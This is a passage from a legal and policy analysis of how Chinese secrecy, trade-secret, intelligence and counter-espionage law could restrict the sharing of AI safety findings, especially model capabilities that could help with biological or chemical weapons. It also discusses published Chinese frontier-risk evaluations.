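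Article 15 of the 2015 Provisions requires a finding to be protected before anyone has decided that it is secret. The company should limit the result to the people who need it and stop any plan to publish it. It should also take the files off its ordinary network, because Article 31 bars people from storing scientific secrets on unclassified computers or sending them over the internet. A private developer may have no classified system, and a new one must pass a secrecy department's inspection before use. An offline computer in a locked room is probably the developer's best option for the first few days.

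The company needs to find out whether a catalogue lists the matter, because that determines which procedure applies. It may have no access to the catalogues, but it can ask the provincial secrecy department, describing the finding in general terms so that the question does not reveal the content.

The two sets of rules differ slightly on where a unit without designating authority should apply. Under the 2015 Provisions, it applies to its superior body or, if it has none, to the department in charge of its business. If it has neither, it applies to the provincial science department. Under Article 11 of the 2025 Designation Provisions, a unit with no superior applies to either the department in charge or a secrecy department, if the one it chooses has the necessary authority. The Zhejiang science department is a provincial organ and could reasonably count as the department in charge of a scientific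 result, so applying there would probably satisfy both sets of rules. A company that regards the cyberspace or industry authorities as its main regulator could justify applying to them instead. The list of organs that may delegate designating power will not settle the matter, because secrecy departments publish it only "within the relevant scope".

If the matter is unlisted, the company's responsible person proposes a secrecy level, a duration and permitted readers. The matter then goes to the provincial secrecy department or, for a top secret proposal, to the national one. If the company has already sent it to the science department, that department cannot apply the harm test and decide, because the 2025 rules limit its power of original designation to listed matters. It would have to pass the question on.

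A decision to designate a finding a scientific secret sets its name, secrecy level, duration, core points and who may read it. A decision against designation means the finding is not a state secret, although other rules may still restrict it. If the company disagrees with a designation, Article 26 of the Implementing Regulations lets an organ or unit object first to the body that made the designation and then to a secrecy department. Until the dispute ends, everyone must protect the matter at the highest level that any side has proposed.

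Under Article 15 of the 2015 Provisions, an independent researcher with the same finding could apply to the provincial science department only after an evaluation and tests had shown that the result was mature and reliable. This requirement suits an invention better than a warning, which may be most urgent while it is still uncertain. Outside evaluation would also reveal the finding to more people.

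### Whether such a company is a "unit"

The Hangzhou company might argue that none of this applies to it, because it is not one of the "organs and units" that carry most secrecy duties. Article 7 of the State Secrets Law defines these as state organs and units that involve state secrets (涉及国家秘密的单位). This definition is circular for a company with its first sensitive finding, because the company meets it only after somebody has designated the finding a state secret.

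The narrow reading limits the term to institutions already inside the system, such as ministries, state laboratories and contractors with classified work. Much of the law supports this reading. Organs and units must run a secrecy office or appoint someone to the job, budget for the work and report on it every year, and it would be odd to expect this of every firm that might discover something sensitive. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* translates the phrase as government agencies and "related entities", which also suggests some tie to the state. But that translation appears in a discussion of work secrets, where the link with government is stronger than in science.

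On the broad reading, any institution becomes a unit once it produces a matter that needs designation. Article 15 of the 2015 Provisions is the best evidence for this reading because it provides for units with neither a superior body nor a department in charge, which describes a private company far better than a state institute. The article also covers individuals, and it would be strange to require a lone researcher to apply for designation but not a large company.

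The broad reading is more convincing for the company's first duties, protecting the finding and applying for designation. That does not mean the company must also meet all the administrative requirements before the finding is designated. If officials do designate it, the company plainly holds a state secret, and the choice of reading no longer matters.

Refusing to apply might not prevent officials from intervening either. Article 49 of the 2025 Designation Provisions lets a superior body or the department in charge correct a lower unit's designation mistakes by making the decision itself. It is debatable whether a private company counts as "lower" than its regulator, but a regulator that had heard about the finding would have an argument for intervening.

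### Whether registration counts as market access

Article 16 of the 2015 Provisions covers secret matters that concern a technology or product subject to market access control (市场准入管理). Requests to designate these matters as secret go to the State Council department that approves access. Providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public generally have to register with the cyberspace authorities. If this registration is a form of market access control, the right recipient may be the national cyberspace regulator rather than the provincial science department.

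The official definition of market access supports the opposite reading. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (国家发展改革委, 2025), says the national market access list covers industries, fields and business activities that the state prohibits or allows only with government permission. All lawful access controls must appear on this one list. The 2025 edition cut it from 117 items to 106. Registration (备案) is formally different from permission (许可) because a registrant files information rather than applying for a licence.

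In practice, registration works much like approval if a provider cannot lawfully launch its service until the authorities accept its registration. Article 16 also dates from 2015, before the first nationwide list appeared in 2018, so its drafters cannot have had the list in mind. The article covers technologies and products, whereas the list deals mainly with who may enter a line of business.

Registration alone probably does not trigger Article 16, which requires a department that "approves" access. The article is also hard to apply to a model that the company never offers to the public, because there is no access to approve. It would apply more plausibly if the model were part of a product that needs a licence for other reasons, such as a medical device. A company that chose the wrong office would probably face few consequences if it had protected the finding and applied promptly.

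### State funding and classified contracts

State funding brings officials into the process earlier, at the project stages listed in Article 17 of the 2015 Provisions, but it does not make a finding secret. The Hangzhou company had to raise the question of secrecy itself, whereas in a state-funded project the funding body is likely to raise it. A company in such a project will also find it easier to identify a department in charge.

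Technical reports add another check, because someone has to choose a secrecy grade for each one, even if nobody had thought of the project as sensitive. The science ministry's standard for these reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, has five grades: open, restricted and the three levels of state secret. Its definition of a report covers negative results as well as positive ones, so a safety test that went badly belongs in the report too.

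University research follows a similar pattern. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院大学涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理实施细则* treats a thesis as classified if it comes from a classified project, or if its content involves state secrets even though the project was not classified. The student and supervisor must apply for a classification level before the thesis proposal. This works when they already know the subject is sensitive, but a student who discovers a model's dangerous capability halfway through the research is past the normal point for applying.

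A classified contract changes the company's position much more. Under Article 49 of the Implementing Regulations, the agency that commissions the work sets its secrecy level, signs a secrecy agreement with the company and supervises the whole process. The company then clearly counts as a unit that involves state secrets. It must have existed for at least a year, with no criminal record and no recent leak. The staff who do the classified work must normally be Chinese citizens. Results that spell out the classified task receive the same level as the task through derivative designation, so the company doesn't need to ask a higher authority to decide it.

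Only some of these companies need a formal secrecy licence. Article 48 requires one for weapons research and production, building classified information systems or military facilities, and making or repairing the media that hold secrets. Testing a civilian model for an agency would often fall outside these categories, and the agency then only has to check that the company is competent and can keep secrets.

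If the project itself is classified, Article 34 of the 2015 Provisions also requires secrecy agreements at every level, from the funding body down to the individual researcher. In principle, the company may not employ foreign staff on the project, and it must review papers, patents and foreign exchanges beforehand. A developer with an international safety team could therefore have to take some of its testers off the project before they had found anything.

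When several bodies produce a secret together, the lead body designates it after asking the others for their views, under Article 36 of the 2025 Designation Provisions. If a state institute runs the test and a company only supplies the model, the company may comment on secrecy but does not decide.

### Penalties and incentives

Officials can be disciplined for classifying too much as well as too little. Article 51 of the 2025 Designation Provisions lists ten kinds of misconduct by the people who propose and approve designations, including failing to designate what should be secret, designating what should not be, exceeding one's authority and failing to declassify in time. Usually, the official's own organ or unit corrects the mistake and gives the official "criticism and education". Formal discipline and a circulated notice follow only if the consequences are serious. Article 58 of the State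 Secrets Law also treats overclassification and underclassification alike.

An official nevertheless risks more by wrongly leaving a finding unclassified than by wrongly classifying it. Suppose a provincial official decides that a finding is not secret, the company publishes it, and somebody later uses it in an attack. The harm is visible, and investigators can trace it to the official who signed the decision. If the official wrongly classifies the finding, the main harm may be that a foreign developer never receives a warning. That developer does not know what it has missed and cannot complain, so "serious consequences" would be very hard to prove.

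The rules on leaks add to the imbalance. Article 67 of the Implementing Regulations provides for discipline, and for prosecution if there is a crime, when a body has failed to designate, change or lift secrecy as the law requires and a leak occurs. Too little secrecy is far more likely than too much to lead to such a case. A secrecy department can also decide during a criminal investigation that leaked material was a state secret, so companies have a reason to ask before they publish.

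Organisations also have reasons not to classify a finding. Classified material is expensive to protect, and small mistakes with it can have large consequences. Under the national secrecy department's rules for leak investigations (*泄密案件查处办法*), in force since January 2018, information counts as leaked if it goes beyond its permitted circle and nobody can prove that no unauthorised person learned it. A missing top secret document counts as a leak if nobody finds it within 10 days, and a missing document at a lower level counts as one after 60 days. An organisation that classifies a finding takes on these risks for years, so a company in particular may prefer not to ask for classification.

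Officials also face pressure from above to classify selectively. When the revised State Secrets Law came out, a senior official called precise designation the basis of protecting secrets and timely declassification a practical necessity, according to Mengcheng county government's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024). Secrecy departments inspect designation work, and provincial rules specify faults to look for. Under Article 28 of the Henan secrecy measures, for example, they must have a designation corrected if the body that made it lacked the authority or did not follow the catalogue.

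These checks work best for routine matters, where an inspector can compare the decision with a list. They are weaker for a new kind of AI finding, because the list has no entry for it and the official has only two weeks to decide. Classifying the finding, at least at the confidential level, is then usually safer for the official's career.

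## Information that is restricted without being a state secret

Many capability findings will probably never reach a secrecy official, because the company that made them decides they are not state secrets or never asks. A finding that is not a state secret falls outside the ban on giving state secrets to foreign recipients, but sending it abroad can still break other laws. Most of these laws apply even if no one made a formal decision about the information before it was shared, so a laboratory may not learn that a restriction applied until an investigation has begun.

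| Category | What it covers | Who decides that it applies | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | Matters bearing on national security and interests, determined by legal procedure | A body with designating power or a secrecy department | Everyone |
| Trade secret (商业秘密) | Valuable commercial information that its holder keeps confidential | The holder, then a regulator or court if there is a dispute | Employees, partners and competitors |
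| Work secret (工作秘密) | Information from official work whose leak would have some adverse effect | The organ or unit that holds it | Officials and staff of that body |
| Intelligence (情报) | Undisclosed matters bearing on national security and interests | A court | Anyone who supplies it to a foreign recipient |
| Other documents and data under the Counter-Espionage Law | Documents, data, materials and articles bearing on national security and interests | State security organs | Anyone who acts with or for a foreign party |

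### Trade secrets

A private company's internal test results fit most naturally under trade secret law. The market regulator's Provisions on Trade Secret Protection, *商业秘密保护规定*, took effect on 1 June 2026. According to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*, they define a trade secret as technical, business or other commercial information that is not publicly known, has commercial value and is protected by confidentiality measures. They now also list data, algorithms and code.

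An unpublished test report on a restricted server clearly meets the conditions on publicity and protection. Some parts of the finding have clearer commercial value than others. Expert questions are expensive to write and a competitor could reuse them, while detailed scores would reveal where the model is weak. The conclusion that the model is dangerous has less obvious value, although a competitor could use it to win over worried customers.

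The holder of a trade secret owns it and may disclose it, but a company cannot decide on its own to release a state secret. Trade secret law would not require the Hangzhou company to ask any official before sending its finding to a foreign developer under a confidentiality agreement.

The risk is greater for an employee who thinks the company is wrong to stay silent and sends the warning without permission. In China, trade secret infringement can bring criminal liability if the losses or illegal gains exceed 300,000 yuan (about $41,000), according to China Services Info's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025). An employee who isn't paid for the warning makes no gain, so prosecutors would have to prove a loss, such as cancelled contracts, and losing a single customer could cost a large developer that much.

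Criminal Law Article 219-1, in force since 2021, is a more serious threat to the same employee. It makes illegally supplying trade secrets to foreign institutions, organisations or individuals a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. The basic offence requires no particular loss, so an employee who warns a foreign laboratory could face prosecution even if the company lost nothing.

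The 2026 Provisions also extend protection beyond China's borders, which could affect a foreign tester who received a Chinese company's results under contract and passed them on. The Provisions have 31 articles, up from 12 in the 1995 rules they replaced, but Hogan Lovells' *China updates administrative trade secret protection* cautions that their real impact will become clear only through enforcement. Market regulators at city level or above normally handle cases about technical secrets, so the officials involved would usually have no national security role.

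### Work secrets

Work secrets matter most when a government body takes part in the testing. Under Article 64 of the State Secrets Law, organs and units must protect matters they produce or obtain while performing their functions if those matters are not state secrets but leaking them would have "certain adverse effects" (一定不利影响). Separate management measures govern how they do so.

The legislature made this definition vaguer while revising the law. According to NPC Observer's comparison, the October 2023 draft listed the harms as obstructing the body's normal work or adversely affecting national security or the public interest, and it required the body to determine that a matter was a work secret. The final text omits both and leaves the details to the separate measures. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) found it unclear what would count as a work secret. No national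 measures that would clarify this are known to have been published.

Article 64 probably does not cover a private company's test of its own product. "Functions" (职能) usually means the duties of a public body, and a company that checks its software before a launch is running its business. Geopolitechs also argues that the work-secret category is aimed at officials, since the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required civil servants to keep work secrets, but concedes that the new article created a more ambiguous area. The public does have one clear duty under Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law, which requires citizens and organisations to keep confidential any work secrets they know about counter-espionage.

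Once the company reports its finding to a regulator, the regulator may treat the information as a work secret because it obtained it in the course of its functions. If it does, its staff could not freely pass the information to a foreign government. The company could probably still share its own copy, because Article 64 places the duty on the organ or unit, but it may not be free to forward a report that the regulator writes about the finding. A state testing institute produces almost all its results in the course of its functions, so work secrecy could obstruct exchanges between government institutes even when nobody has classified anything.

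Local rules can keep information restricted after it stops being a state secret. Under Article 35 of the Henan secrecy measures, a declassified matter that meets the test for a work secret must be treated as one, and nobody may publish it without the consent of the body that classified it. A laboratory in Henan could therefore still need permission to publish a finding after its secrecy period ends.

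Some institutions have similar categories of their own. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules, *西北农林科技大学保密工作暂行办法*, create "internal matters" (内部事项), which are not state secrets but are unsuitable for release for a certain time. The provision that defines them contains no test of harm, so a researcher there could find internal matters harder to predict than state secrets.

The penalties for leaking internal information are usually employment sanctions. *机关单位内部信息外泄案件观察* (2019) describes a 2015 case in which inspectors found four files with secrecy markings on the unclassified computer of a manager surnamed Zuo at a state-owned company. An official appraisal found that none was a state secret, although all were internal material unsuitable for publication. The company still demoted Zuo and withheld half a year's performance bonus. According to the Ministry of State Security's *涉密人员换工作，要注意点啥？*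 (2026), people who have handled classified work must keep work secrets as well as state secrets after leaving a job. A tester who moved from a state institute to a private developer would therefore remain bound by the institute's restrictions.

### Intelligence under Article 111

Article 111 of the Criminal Law is the most serious risk for someone who shares abroad a finding not designated a state secret. It punishes stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence for foreign institutions, organisations or individuals. In *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2001), the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" as matters that bear on national security and interests and either are not yet public or, under relevant rules, should not be public.

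Intelligence, like a state secret, must bear on national security and interests, but it needs no designation. No official has to approve a classification level or mark the document, and no catalogue has to list the subject. A court can decide that information was intelligence after someone has sent it.

An unpublished finding that a model helps people build weapons could easily meet the definition, since it is hard to argue that weapons have no bearing on national security. A company's better defence is that it did not provide the finding "illegally". If no rule prohibits the company from giving its own test result to a foreign developer, it can argue that it did so lawfully, because information can meet the definition without any rule against sharing it. This argument would be much weaker if the company had ignored an official instruction to stay silent.

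The lack of a secrecy marking is not a reliable defence. Under Article 5 of the court's interpretation, a person who knows or should know that an unmarked matter bears on national security and interests, and illegally supplies it to a foreign recipient, commits the offence of supplying state secrets. This is awkward for safety testers, because a warning has to explain why the finding is dangerous, and that explanation is also evidence that the sender knew it mattered for national security.

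The rules on internet use may also treat a private warning more harshly than open publication. Under Article 6 of the interpretation, sending state secrets or intelligence to a foreign recipient online falls under Article 111. Publishing state secrets online falls, in serious cases, under Article 398, the general offence of leaking them, and Article 6 does not mention publishing intelligence. On the wording alone, a company that posted an undesignated finding publicly would be in a better legal position than one that emailed it to a single foreign laboratory. Dangerous findings call for the opposite treatment, because a private warning gives attackers less help. However, prosecutors might argue that posting a finding online supplies it to foreign readers.

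The usual sentence under Article 111 is five to ten years. Minor cases carry five years or less, and especially serious ones carry ten years to life. The interpretation ordinarily treats cases involving intelligence, or a single secret at the confidential level, as minor, but serious harm can raise the sentence. The death penalty is also possible in theory, because Article 113, as reproduced by CYRILLA, an online collection of laws on digital rights, allows it for most crimes of endangering national security if the harm is extremely serious, and does not exempt Article 111.

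### Documents and data under the Counter-Espionage Law

The Counter-Espionage Law, *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), covers more kinds of information than Article 111. Article 4 defines espionage to include stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence and "other documents, data, materials or articles" that bear on national security and interests. The 2023 revision added this last category.

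The text does not require these other documents to be unpublished, so read literally it could cover a public report. It would be strange, though, to accuse someone of stealing or illegally providing a document that anyone can download. The addition is more likely to matter for raw data and test materials. Prosecutors might struggle to argue that a folder of chemistry questions and model answers is intelligence, but it is certainly data and could bear on national security.

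Under Article 4, a foreign institution, organisation or individual must commit, instigate or fund the act, or someone in China must collude with them (相勾结). The foreign party need not be a spy agency, so a university or an AI developer could qualify. An unsolicited warning fits this definition poorly because the sender has not colluded with anyone. State security officers would find it easier to call it collusion if a foreign institute had paid for the test and then asked for the results.

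The penalties are lower for this wider class of documents. Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers only state secrets and intelligence, so supplying other documents is not by itself an offence under that article. State security organs can still punish espionage that is not a crime with a warning, a fine or up to 15 days of detention, and even a short detention could end a researcher's career in the field.

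### Appraisal after the fact

When investigators need to know whether leaked information was a state secret, and at what level, they ask the national or a provincial secrecy department to appraise it (鉴定) under Article 53 of the State Secrets Law. In cases under the Counter-Espionage Law, the same departments appraise whether a matter is intelligence, under Article 38 of that law.

Article 53 does not settle whether an appraisal can find that a matter was a state secret when nobody had designated it. The requirement of legal procedure in Article 2 suggests that it cannot, but the penalties for failing to designate a matter make more sense if it can. Article 53 also does not specify whether the appraiser must use the catalogue in force when the information was shared.

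Recent official cases show that people misjudge what is secret, but they do not answer this question. In November 2026 the secrecy-education outlet 保密观 described several leaks through WeChat in *@机关、单位工作人员：警惕！他们就这样泄了密* (2026). A city official surnamed Zhang quoted a classified document in a draft speech, thinking that a sentence or two could not be secret, and sent the draft to a chat group. An appraisal put the draft at the confidential level. A publicity officer surnamed Hu wrote a news item from classified documents, believing that all the sensitive content had been removed, but an appraisal found that the published item involved material at the secret level.

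Both leaks came from already classified documents, unlike a private company's first finding. The cases still show that an honest belief that information is harmless does not prevent punishment, since Zhang received a formal warning and Hu a serious demerit. Appraisal can also favour the person under investigation. In the Zuo case, the appraiser found that files with secrecy markings were not secrets.

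### The case of Xue Feng

The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist, more closely resembles that of someone who shares undesignated information. Xue worked for IHS, an American energy consultancy, and collected information about China's oil industry. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison. According to Dui Hua, an American organisation that follows criminal justice in China, the case involved 15 geological reports classed as intelligence, together with an item about oil.

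The oil item was a database of Chinese wells. Xue's defenders said officials classified the data only after he obtained it, but this is disputed, and no known published appraisal gives the date. If the defenders were right, the case is strong evidence that the authorities can treat a matter as a state secret retroactively. Otherwise, Xue obtained an existing secret, and the database is not evidence of how the authorities treat undesignated information.

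The 15 reports matter whichever account is correct, because the court held Xue responsible for material it called intelligence. They were probably not the main reason for the long sentence, since supplying intelligence alone normally carries a maximum of five years. Dui Hua notes that supplying more than three secrets at the confidential level can bring up to ten years, so the classification of the oil data could have greatly affected the sentence.

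The case also shows how broadly a court may interpret national security. Companies in many countries trade geological reports about rocks and oil, and a finding about weapons is more directly connected with security. But Xue was gathering information about a strategic state industry for a foreign buyer, whereas a developer that reports a danger in its own model discloses its own information. A court could reasonably treat the developer's disclosure as less serious, but no known decision does so.

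### The July 2026 talks

Chinese officials may want to bring AI technology further under security law. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other technology companies, mainly about whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). One anonymous source told Reuters that officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

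The evidence for this proposal is thin. Three people described the meetings, but only one mentioned the offence, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded to questions. Two sources said officials were still discussing the scope of the restrictions, which might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish whether or when any of the restrictions would take effect. It remains unclear whether officials pursued the idea of a new offence.

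If the proposal became law, its effect would depend largely on the meaning of "proprietary AI technology". Model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, would almost certainly qualify, and so would unpublished training methods. A test method might also qualify, especially if its prompts exposed how the company's safeguards worked. A bare warning that a model can help with a cyberattack contains no technology in the usual sense.

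The National Security Law of 2015 is mainly a statement of principles and sets no criminal penalties of its own, so a new offence would probably require amending the Criminal Law. Illegally supplying a company's trade secrets abroad is already a crime. The proposal's main effect could therefore be to treat AI leaks as offences against the state as well as against the company. A developer might then find it harder to argue that it had the right to share its own information.

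### Whether vague categories deter more than designation

These vague categories arguably discourage sharing more than formal designation does. A company with a designated finding knows that it needs official approval to send the finding abroad, and may also know which parts are unclassified. Without a designation, the company has to guess whether a court might later treat the finding as intelligence, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to share nothing. The uncertainty also affects far more findings, because officials can classify only a limited number.

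Businesses and lawyers have complained about this kind of uncertainty. Zhang reported in *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision* that when the draft State Secrets Law appeared in October 2023, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China asked for clearer terms so that companies could know the limits. He Zhiwei, a criminal lawyer in Beijing, warned that almost any government body might label something a state secret and violate people's rights. Because these complaints were about state secrets themselves, they also suggest that designation is less predictable in practice than the argument assumes.

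Official publicity may add to the caution. In January 2024 the Ministry of State Security published a list of ten kinds of conduct that could lead to questioning, ranging from spying to owning a miniature camera (Hsia 2024, *10 offenses that could lead to getting hauled in to 'drink tea'*). Online platforms also have a reason to remove doubtful posts, because since 2024 Article 34 of the State Secrets Law has required them to stop transmitting information merely suspected (涉嫌) of leaking state secrets. The 2010 version did not include the word "suspected".

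The main counterargument is that China has recently tried to make secrecy narrower and more precise, notably through the principle of minimal classification in Article 4 of the 2025 Designation Provisions. Geopolitechs also argues that foreign commentators have exaggerated the danger of China's security laws, and describes most of the 2024 changes as technical updates and clarifications.

This reply works better for state secrets than for the neighbouring categories. Article 4 applies to organs and units when they designate secrets, not to courts deciding what counts as intelligence or state security officers applying the Counter-Espionage Law. Narrower classification could also move information into the vaguer categories, as the Henan rule on declassified matters does. There is little evidence that the new principle has changed practice, since the Provisions are recent and there are no known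 published figures on designations under them.

Neither side has direct evidence about AI. No known study has surveyed Chinese laboratories on whether they withheld a safety finding and why, and companies that stay silent rarely explain why. Reports that officials have tightened travel approval for AI staff suggest a more restrictive climate but do not show which law worries researchers most.

Designating a finding probably does more than vague categories to prevent it from being shared, because sending a designated finding abroad without approval is clearly illegal. Vague categories leave room for a lawful warning, which a company with good legal advice and friendly regulators may give. Across the industry, though, vague categories could suppress more warnings, because they affect every finding that somebody might later connect with national security.

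## Could a finding about help with weapons be designated

Vague offences matter less if officials can simply classify the finding itself. The rules support an argument that they can do so when a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. It has five premises:

1. The finding is a scientific result, or it falls in another field that the State Secrets Law lists.
2. A leak may cause a harm that the law recognises.
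3. A secrecy catalogue lists the finding, or the procedure for unclear matters covers it.
4. A body with the necessary power decides that the finding is secret.
5. No exclusion applies.

If all five premises are true, the finding is lawfully a state secret. Most of them concern what the rules allow, but one is that somebody has actually decided to designate the finding. No public record shows such a decision for an AI finding.

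### Whether a test result is the right kind of matter

The harm test in the 2015 Provisions applies to scientific matters in general, so it makes little difference whether a developer's safety evaluation is part of a state research project. The strongest objection to designating a finding is that Chinese testers often examine foreign models, and a fact about an American company's product seems an odd thing for China to keep as a state secret.

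The Article 15 route to designation depends on who produced the matter, not on whose product it describes. A Chinese institute's measurements of a foreign fighter aircraft could be secret and, by the same reasoning, so could its measurements of a foreign AI model.

### Whether a leak would do harm

The premise about harm is the most open to dispute. People who want to misuse a public model already have access to it, and news that it is dangerous does not make it more capable. A leaked conclusion can do harm only if it helps an attacker choose the right model or suggests that an attempt is worthwhile. An attacker would learn very little from the conclusion if a dozen models had the same ability, but would find it useful if only one did.

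Scores also vary in how much they reveal. A single average reveals little, but separate scores for each stage of the work would show an attacker which stages the model can do in place of an expert. Results from an uplift trial would also reveal more to an attacker than exam marks.

Disclosing the dangerous output could clearly cause harm, as could disclosing test materials that contain expert answers or working ways past a model's refusals. It is doubtful that disclosing the conclusion alone would cause harm, but the harm test sets such a low threshold that a cautious official could defend classifying even that.

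### Whether the procedure covers it

A finding that no catalogue lists can still be designated secret through the procedure for unclear matters. A finding about help with weapons could therefore be designated whether or not an unpublished catalogue already mentions dangerous AI results.

The choice of catalogue still matters, because the same result about pathogens may have different secrecy levels in the science, health and public security catalogues.

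The law also provides a decision-maker for every kind of laboratory, but someone has to submit the finding. Testers may not do so if they think their result is harmless or have never dealt with secrecy officials. At private companies, this is probably the most common reason a finding would not be designated.

### Whether an exclusion applies

Whether the exclusions for public information and for knowledge that is hard to control apply depends heavily on the facts, and it determines the outcome of several of the cases below. The other exclusions are less likely to help a laboratory that wants its finding to stay unclassified.

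Read literally, the exclusion for trade secrets would exempt nearly every unpublished finding a company makes about its own model. Officials would probably answer that help with weapons is not just a commercial matter.

The exclusion for matters that the public needs to know also fits such a finding poorly, because those who could act on it are mainly developers, governments and laboratory suppliers.

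### Whether biosecurity law adds another ground

Article 17 of China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, leaves the release of major biosecurity information, including warnings of major risks, to government departments. A laboratory that published a nationwide alert about a model might therefore be accused of taking over the government's role. But restricting who may announce information does not make it a state secret.

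The rules on pathogen laboratories apply mainly to people who handle real organisms. A test in which a model answers questions involves no organisms, although an uplift trial with laboratory work might. Neither the Biosecurity Law nor the pathogen rules is known to contain a separate secrecy category for AI results.

Biology could still affect the outcome through the secrecy system itself. A secret's core points may involve sensitive data, and pathogen data would be a natural example. The health catalogue may also list pathogen data.

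### What Shanghai AI Laboratory published

Chinese institutions' own publications are the best evidence of how they treat such findings. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported the results of biological and chemical tests on 18 models. Thirteen had downloadable weights, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

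| Test | What it measured | Human experts | Highest model score | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Finding the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail | 38.4% | 45.1% (o4-mini) | 20.9% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the right fix for a failed protocol | 79.0% | 76.9% (DeepSeek-R1) | 76.9% |
| WMDP-Biology | Exam questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini) | 86.3% |
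| WMDP-Chemistry | The same for chemistry | 43.3% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78.9% |

All 18 models beat the experts on both hazardous-knowledge exams. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each expert figure comes from only two people working without reference materials. On practical troubleshooting, only o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet beat the experts at finding mistakes, and no model beat them at choosing fixes.

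The laboratory also measured how often models refused dangerous requests. On one set of biological prompts, DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% and DeepSeek-R1 50.4%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% when it reasoned before answering. Safeguards were generally weaker in chemistry, where DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of one set of explicitly harmful questions.

Shanghai AI Laboratory interpreted the scores using "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. For troubleshooting, it set the yellow line at 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates on the two protocol tests (61.6% and 21.0%). A model with a lower average error rate would be better than the experts overall. The scores of o4-mini give an average error rate of about 45%, so it came close to the line but did not cross it. Most models crossed the yellow lines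 for hazardous knowledge. The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk.

The tests left out the most sensitive kinds of evidence. The laboratory ran no uplift trials with people and had no access to more hazardous private question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It did not try hard to draw out the models' full abilities, and it did not test whether they could run biological research unaided or operate specialist biological software. It also noted earlier studies in which people using a model did not do significantly better than people using only the internet.

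This publication shows that a state-backed institute could openly report a worrying conclusion about Chinese models, with scores for each one. It is much weaker evidence about how secret material would be treated, because the questions came from public benchmarks, including WMDP, from which the most sensitive information had been removed before release. A Chinese institute that ran its own uplift trial would have new information to keep secret.

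### The gap in the 2026 update

The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports new experiments on cyber offence, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but none on biological or chemical risk. A suspicious reader might conclude that officials had restricted the subject.

The omission may have a more ordinary explanation than secrecy. Liu and colleagues also left out collusion between AI agents, which they had tested in 2025 as a form of online fraud and has no obvious connection with weapons. Their stated reasons for the update included better reasoning and coding and the spread of AI agents, which are more relevant to the subjects they chose. The biological exams may also have been less useful to repeat, because every model had already beaten the expert score on WMDP. The update doesn't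 explain the omission, so secrecy remains possible, but nothing in the update suggests it.

A later publication makes a general ban on publishing conclusions about AI models' biological capabilities unlikely. In November 2026, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* reported that a DeepSeek model exceeded human baselines on some biological tests and might reduce the knowledge needed for certain tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model's chemical knowledge was substantial but not the strongest among the models tested. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but could not revise or veto the findings.

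Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in every area it tested. Publication was relatively easy to justify because an attacker could get more help from those other models. A finding that a Chinese model led the world in a dangerous biological ability would test official tolerance more, but no published Chinese assessment is known to have reported one.

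### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

DeepSeek had been less open a year earlier. In 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao wrote in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the scope and timing of the evaluation were unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek had failed.

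Silence about the results does not show that officials classified them. A company would stay silent if its finding were classified, but also if it preferred not to publish, which is far more common. The tests may not have concerned weapons. An account of the story carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC mentions self-replication and cyber offence, but not biology or chemistry.

DeepSeek also had commercial reasons for silence. Chang and Hsiao relate that Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, told the newspaper that American developers publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. Chinese companies avoid the subject, she said, because a model with known risks is harder to get past regulators and investors. The official pressure in this explanation comes from product regulation and does not require any secrecy decision.

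DeepSeek was reticent about harmless subjects as well. Stanford CRFM, which grades AI developers on disclosure, found in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that the company's account of its V3 training data did not distinguish between pages it had collected itself and existing public datasets. But DeepSeek did publish some unflattering safety results. tech360.tv, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the company's article in Nature described its R1 model as relatively unsafe without external controls. DeepSeek was evidently choosing what to disclose, and the 2025 report gives no sign that a secrecy department made those decisions.

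### A state laboratory tests a closed model

Suppose a university laboratory with a ministry grant runs an uplift trial on a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Volunteers work on a harmless biological task, and those using the model do much better than those using a search engine.

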